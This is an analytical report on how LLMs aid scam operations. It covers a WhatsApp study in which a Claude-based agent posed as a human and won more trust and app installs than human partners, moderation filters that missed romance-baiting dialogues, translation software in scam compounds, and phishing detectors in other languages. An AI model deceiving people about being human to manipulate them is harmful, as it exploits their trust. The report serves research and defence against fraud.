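Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on WhatsApp to test whether an LLM could build trust without an operator. Each participant chatted with two partners, a person and an LLM agent, for at least 15 minutes a day and believed that both were people. The agent was built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some use of GPT-4o. It split long replies into short bursts, added small typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. The human and LLM partners followed similar agendas based on scammers' playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic.

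On the last day, the LLM and the human partner each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% (about ten) installed it when the LLM asked and 18% (about four) when the human did. Participants also gave the LLM higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007, meaning a gap that large would be unlikely if they trusted both equally) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

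The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties. A scammer with months of practice and a supervisor threatening him might do better. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM used a different pretext to recommend a productivity tool, which it had been mentioning since the fifth day. With 22 participants, a more appealing app could account for some of the gap. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, and unlike real targets, the participants had agreed to keep chatting.

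All the participants were proficient in English and had to write in it, so the experiment did not test whether an LLM can win trust across a language barrier. An LLM could be less successful through translation, because systems that translate dialogue are worst at making language suit the social situation, which matters more in a romance than in most conversations.

### Filters that see only a friendly chat

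AI companies offer moderation filters that check text for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three on romance-baiting scams: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. The researchers could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside services, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering first contact and trust-building. Human experts on such scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism.

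None of the filters detected the fraud in any of the dialogues. Llama Guard flagged 2.0% of the dialogues, OpenAI's filter 18.8% and Google's 1.6%, but every flag was a false alarm about a harmless message. One filter flagged an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

Llama Guard could detect fraud when the wording made it obvious. It flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency, and 75.6% of scams about online purchases. The other two filters look mainly for abusive language and caught neither kind. In romance-baiting, the early messages are affectionate and supportive, and the demand for money comes later, usually from a different person. The researchers left out that last stage, so the filters had no request for payment to detect. The filters also checked one message at a time, and a kind question about someone's day looks the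 same whether a scammer or a friend wrote it.

Translation doesn't make a single message easier to recognize as part of a scam, since asking for a warm sentence in Spanish is an ordinary request. OpenAI identified the networks in its cases through information from outside the individual messages. The Urdu-English investigation began with a tip from Meta, and the Poipet investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The "Wrong Number" scammers texted one of OpenAI's own investigators.

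## Translation software in scam compounds and efforts to block it

A worker with dozens of chats open loses time copying every message into ChatGPT and back, so some compounds use software that translates inside the chat window. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, examined two such products with the Associated Press, drawing on interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines who used them. C4ADS published the results in February 2026 in *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo).

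### The two products

KT Smart Translation lets a user log in to accounts on 14 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and Zalo, and chat from one program in more than 100 languages. Users can translate with ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL or South Korea's Papago. Di Girolamo calls all four LLM-powered, but the other three predate ChatGPT, so a vendor could have covered many of these languages without it. KT also has a role-play chatbot, which would have been much harder to build before LLMs. It stores facts the user enters about a profession and suggests replies that suit the character.

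The other product, 007TG, was a suite of 13 tools. One of them, SCRM Champion, put 15 platforms on a single dashboard and drafted automatic replies. According to a job posting for its development, it would also let a scammer check whether a colleague had already approached a target. Another, CloudSeven, took random screenshots of workers' desktops and used AI to write reports on their behaviour. Other tools supplied phone numbers, internet addresses and payment cards.

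Both vendors advertised to Chinese businesses looking for customers abroad, and the Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* notes that the software has legitimate uses. But the vendors sold through Telegram, accepted cryptocurrency and offered features for hiding a user's identity, so Di Girolamo suspects that they deliberately courted criminals. KT's websites carried testimonials under invented names, with photographs taken from unrelated LinkedIn profiles.

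In December 2025, 007TG announced that hackers had compromised its servers and that it was closing. The real reason for the closure is uncertain. Police pressure is another possibility, because trading on Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace popular with scammers, effectively stopped at about the same time.

### Code, adverts and a job posting

Di Girolamo's findings rest on several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

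| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| CloudSeven can call more than 20 AI models and providers | Program code |
| KT offers four translation services and over 100 languages | KT's own websites |
| KT's role-play chatbot runs on GPT-4 | The chatbot's answer when C4ADS asked it |
| SCRM Champion uses OpenAI models | The vendor's published list of APIs |
| SCRM Champion tracks shifts in a target's emotions | The vendor's advertising |
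| SCRM Champion should translate text and audio, with back-translation | A 2024 job posting for a freelance engineer |

The code is the best of these sources, but it shows only what CloudSeven could connect to, not what its users did with it. C4ADS could not read SCRM Champion's code because the vendor had encrypted it. A chatbot's answer about which model it runs on is weak evidence because chatbots often get this wrong. The job posting lists what an anonymous client, apparently connected to 007TG, wanted an engineer to build, but the finished product may not have included all of it.

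AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) summarises wallet data linking the 007TG software suite to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. It is unknown how much of that money the software helped to bring in, and translation was only one of its functions.

### Three languages in one chat

The Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes one of KT's users, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a Malayalam speaker from southern India whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. His targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a pastry chef in Turkey, a port officer in Argentina and a security guard in Poland.

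Suppose the security guard writes in Polish. KT shows the message to the worker in a language he can read, then turns his answer into Polish. Later a supervisor who reads only Chinese can have the whole log translated. Neither of them can judge the Polish, and if a phrase looks odd in Chinese, the supervisor cannot easily tell whether the worker or the software is to blame. (Malayalam is not among the languages of KT's menus, so Koorimannil presumably worked through yet another language, perhaps English.)

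In the SCRM Champion job posting, the client asked for two ways to check translations. One was back-translation, which would let a user who cannot read Polish check that the meaning had survived. The other was a way to send a message to "customer service" for checking before it went to the target. The posting did not specify who would do the checking, but the request suggests that the client did not entirely trust automatic translation.

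Supervisors also use the logs to control workers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026) reports that KT monitored the performance of Koorimannil, who said his captors beat him for poor results.

Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries within a month. That is about 1,700 a day, but he recalled chatting with more than 100 people on a typical shift, so most of the 50,000 probably received little more than an opening message. The Associated Press calls them victims, but the figure does not show how many lost money. It is good evidence that software extended his reach, since one man could hardly have written to all these people in their own languages without it, but the software was not necessarily an LLM.

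### Whom the compounds can recruit

Di Girolamo goes further and writes that scam operators "can now recruit workers regardless of their language skills". The source is a 2024 notice from the Bali Process, an intergovernmental forum on people smuggling and trafficking, not anything C4ADS found in the software.

KT's menus come in Chinese, English, Arabic and several Southeast Asian languages, but also in Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic, Oromo and Mizo, a language of a small state in northeast India. Vendors translate menus for the people who will use the software, so KT evidently expected workers who speak these languages. Its chatbots, however, reply in Chinese by default even when the question is in another language, which suggests that much of the additional help was meant for Chinese speakers.

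The workforce in scam compounds has become more international. Fortune (2025) reports that early workers came from China and other Chinese-speaking countries. A later Fortune article (2025) cites United Nations estimates of hundreds of thousands of workers from more than 50 countries. The Associated Press interviewed about three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries.

But workers' nationalities are a poor test of the claim. A gang that wants to defraud Americans may recruit Kenyans because they speak English, and in that case a more varied workforce shows that language skills still matter a great deal. Pulitzer Center's *‘A Global Monster’* (2024) reports that the industry also turned to new groups, especially English speakers, because China did more to protect its citizens. One woman in that account answered an online advert for customer service work in 2022, probably before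 ChatGPT's release.

Cases of workers writing in languages they do not know are stronger evidence. Koorimannil is one such worker, and the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described others. The Poipet network in Cambodia also used ChatGPT to translate messages between its own staff, so even coworkers did not need to share a language. Compounds can therefore probably use people they would once have turned away, but we can't tell from these cases how many such people they have recruited.

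Job adverts could help to settle this. OpenAI says the Poipet network advertised "chatter" jobs, promising flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits, but does not mention whether the adverts required any languages. If adverts for comparable jobs required English or Chinese in 2021 but no longer did by 2025, that would be much better evidence than a count of passports.

The humanitarian experts in Fortune's later article expect AI to replace many of the workers. So far the compounds do not seem to be emptying. In satellite images of Myanmar, the Associated Press found at least 25 compounds built since a crackdown in autumn 2025, though some may replace sites that the crackdown closed.

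### What account bans achieve

If KT lost its access to ChatGPT, its users could still use its three other translators, though the tone of their conversations would probably be poorer. CloudSeven's list of more than 20 models and providers includes Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Anyone can download and run some versions of these models, so no company can fully withdraw them. Banning a gang's account delays the gang and may make its messages less persuasive, but it can still translate.

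OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often respond to a ban by changing some of their behaviour and trying to restart. After WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups run by one centre, probably in Cambodia, its operators told targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

The bans vary widely in size. OpenAI banned three accounts based on the Associated Press's findings. In May 2026, the US government's Scam Center Strike Force spent four days working with Meta, SpaceX, Google and other companies, and together they disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, seized satellite internet terminals and shut down servers. The larger operation removed accounts that scammers use to reach victims, which they cannot recover by switching to another language model. However, they can buy new accounts, and several of 007TG's tools were designed to create and manage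 accounts in bulk. The operation's effect is hard to judge without knowing how many accounts the gangs had replaced a month later.

Sharing leads has a better record than any check on the text itself. A messaging company can see one account writing to hundreds of strangers, and an AI company can see the drafts, but neither sees the whole fraud. OpenAI says it and Meta each shared information that contributed to further investigations and enforcement. The Poipet case began with a shared lead, and OpenAI then passed signals on to other companies and the authorities. This is good evidence that sharing exposes networks, but there is no comparable evidence that it reduces losses.

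### Identity checks and tracking

Di Girolamo makes five proposals. Companies that supply AI and translation would check customers' identities before granting API access and track the volume and origin of translation requests more closely. Platforms would have a standard way to report abuse. Police would record which outside services a suspect program relies on and use formal criteria to decide when a vendor is knowingly helping scammers.

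Identity checks would probably have worked better against KT than against 007TG. KT claims to belong to a Singaporean company that does not appear in Singapore's register, so KT should have failed a check of that name. 007TG was very likely the same business as HiSeven, which would have passed as a registered Singaporean company with an office in Malaysia and a 2024 agreement with Alibaba Cloud. The checks would also miss workers who use ordinary ChatGPT accounts instead of an API, as Duncan Okindo and his fellow captives did, and anyone who runs a downloaded model.

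Tracking translation requests does not require anyone to read the messages, but honest businesses can look very similar to scam compounds. The Manila Times' *AI may not steal many jobs after all* (2024) describes Alorica, an American company whose customer service staff use AI translation to talk to people in 200 languages and 75 dialects. Like a scam compound, it has many workers chatting with strangers abroad in languages they do not speak. The origin of a request could help distinguish the two, but many scam workers use VPNs to hide it.

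Blocking every account with this pattern would cut off call centres, exporters and aid agencies, while the gangs moved to another service. Tracking would be better used to help translation companies choose which accounts to investigate, especially when a messaging company has already reported the same customer. The value of those reports is one reason to put the standard reporting system first.

The proposed criteria for vendors address a gap in the law. Fraud is a crime everywhere, but Di Girolamo finds it unclear whether vendors of the software are liable. China has gone furthest against vendors. Its authorities seized the website of Haiwang SCRM, a similar product, in late 2025, and its Ministry of Public Security has proposed a law aimed at such suppliers. The United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have new rules that require companies to do more against scams or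 face penalties, while the United States relies on voluntary cooperation. The Associated Press found no evidence that the American companies had broken any law.

Shutting down a vendor does not remove demand for its software. By 12 December 2025, another software company had published a post on how to choose a safer alternative to 007TG. But customers lose working time when they have to move their accounts, records and staff to a new system. In an article from the Pulitzer Center, experts argue that relatively small interventions could start to erode the syndicates' business model. Bans and checks raise the cost of working in a foreign language or handling each reply.

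Other measures target the proceeds of scams, so they apply whatever software the fraudster used and do not affect honest users of translation software. The US Department of Justice reports that American authorities have restrained more than $700 million in cryptocurrency allegedly tied to the laundering of scam money.

### Phishing detectors outside English

Email filters can block fraud without identifying the sender, but they must work in the recipient's language. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues machine-translated a set of English emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, and asked three LLMs to label every email as safe or phishing. Each language had 170 legitimate emails and 9 phishing emails. The table gives the false positive rates, the share of legitimate emails that a model wrongly marked as phishing.

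| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was by far the most accurate of the three on legitimate English mail, but in the other languages it wrongly flagged an average of 24.1% of legitimate emails, ten times its English rate. GPT-4o's average rose only to 13.7%. In Bangla, Claude marked 61 emails as phishing, and 52 of them were legitimate. People would soon turn off a filter that made so many mistakes. Phishing also usually makes up a smaller share of real mail than it did in this test, so an even larger share of the flagged emails would be false alarms.

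The models caught eight or nine of the nine phishing emails in every language. With only nine emails, one miss lowers the detection rate by 11 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence of how much fraud the models would miss.

The translations may have caused part of the rise in false alarms. Two of the study's three prompts told the models to treat bad grammar as a warning sign, so a stilted translation of an American business email could easily look suspicious. Emails that Bangla speakers wrote themselves would be a fairer test. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

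In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui studied a cheaper kind of detector, small language models trained specifically to sort emails, and tested whether training in English carries over to Japanese. They had only 20 real Japanese phishing emails, which they used to adapt two small open models. They then generated a collection of 9,159 emails, about 61% of them phishing.

Six phishing detectors trained without any Japanese examples were right about 42% to 55% of the time. Labeling every email as phishing would have been right 61% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 76% and 89% when Japanese made up a tenth of the training data, and was between 76% and 95% when it made up half. According to the abstract, models built specifically for Japanese performed best, but a multilingual model had the highest score, 95.0%, and the two Japanese models scored a fraction of a point lower.

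The high scores probably overstate how well the detectors recognize phishing. The totals in the paper imply that all the phishing emails came from the adapted models and all the legitimate ones from the original versions. A detector could therefore have scored well by telling the two sets of models apart, without learning much about phishing. Many of the emails also contained strange Japanese or stray English words, and some ended with a note that they were simulated. Meléndez and colleagues did not test the detectors on real phishing emails or ask people how convincing the generated ones were.

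The failure of the detectors trained only in English is easier to believe, and they need local examples to train on. Japan should have plenty, because people there report so many phishing messages. Fraudsters can already write in Bangla and Kinyarwanda, but speakers of those languages may have to wait longer for a filter that works in them.
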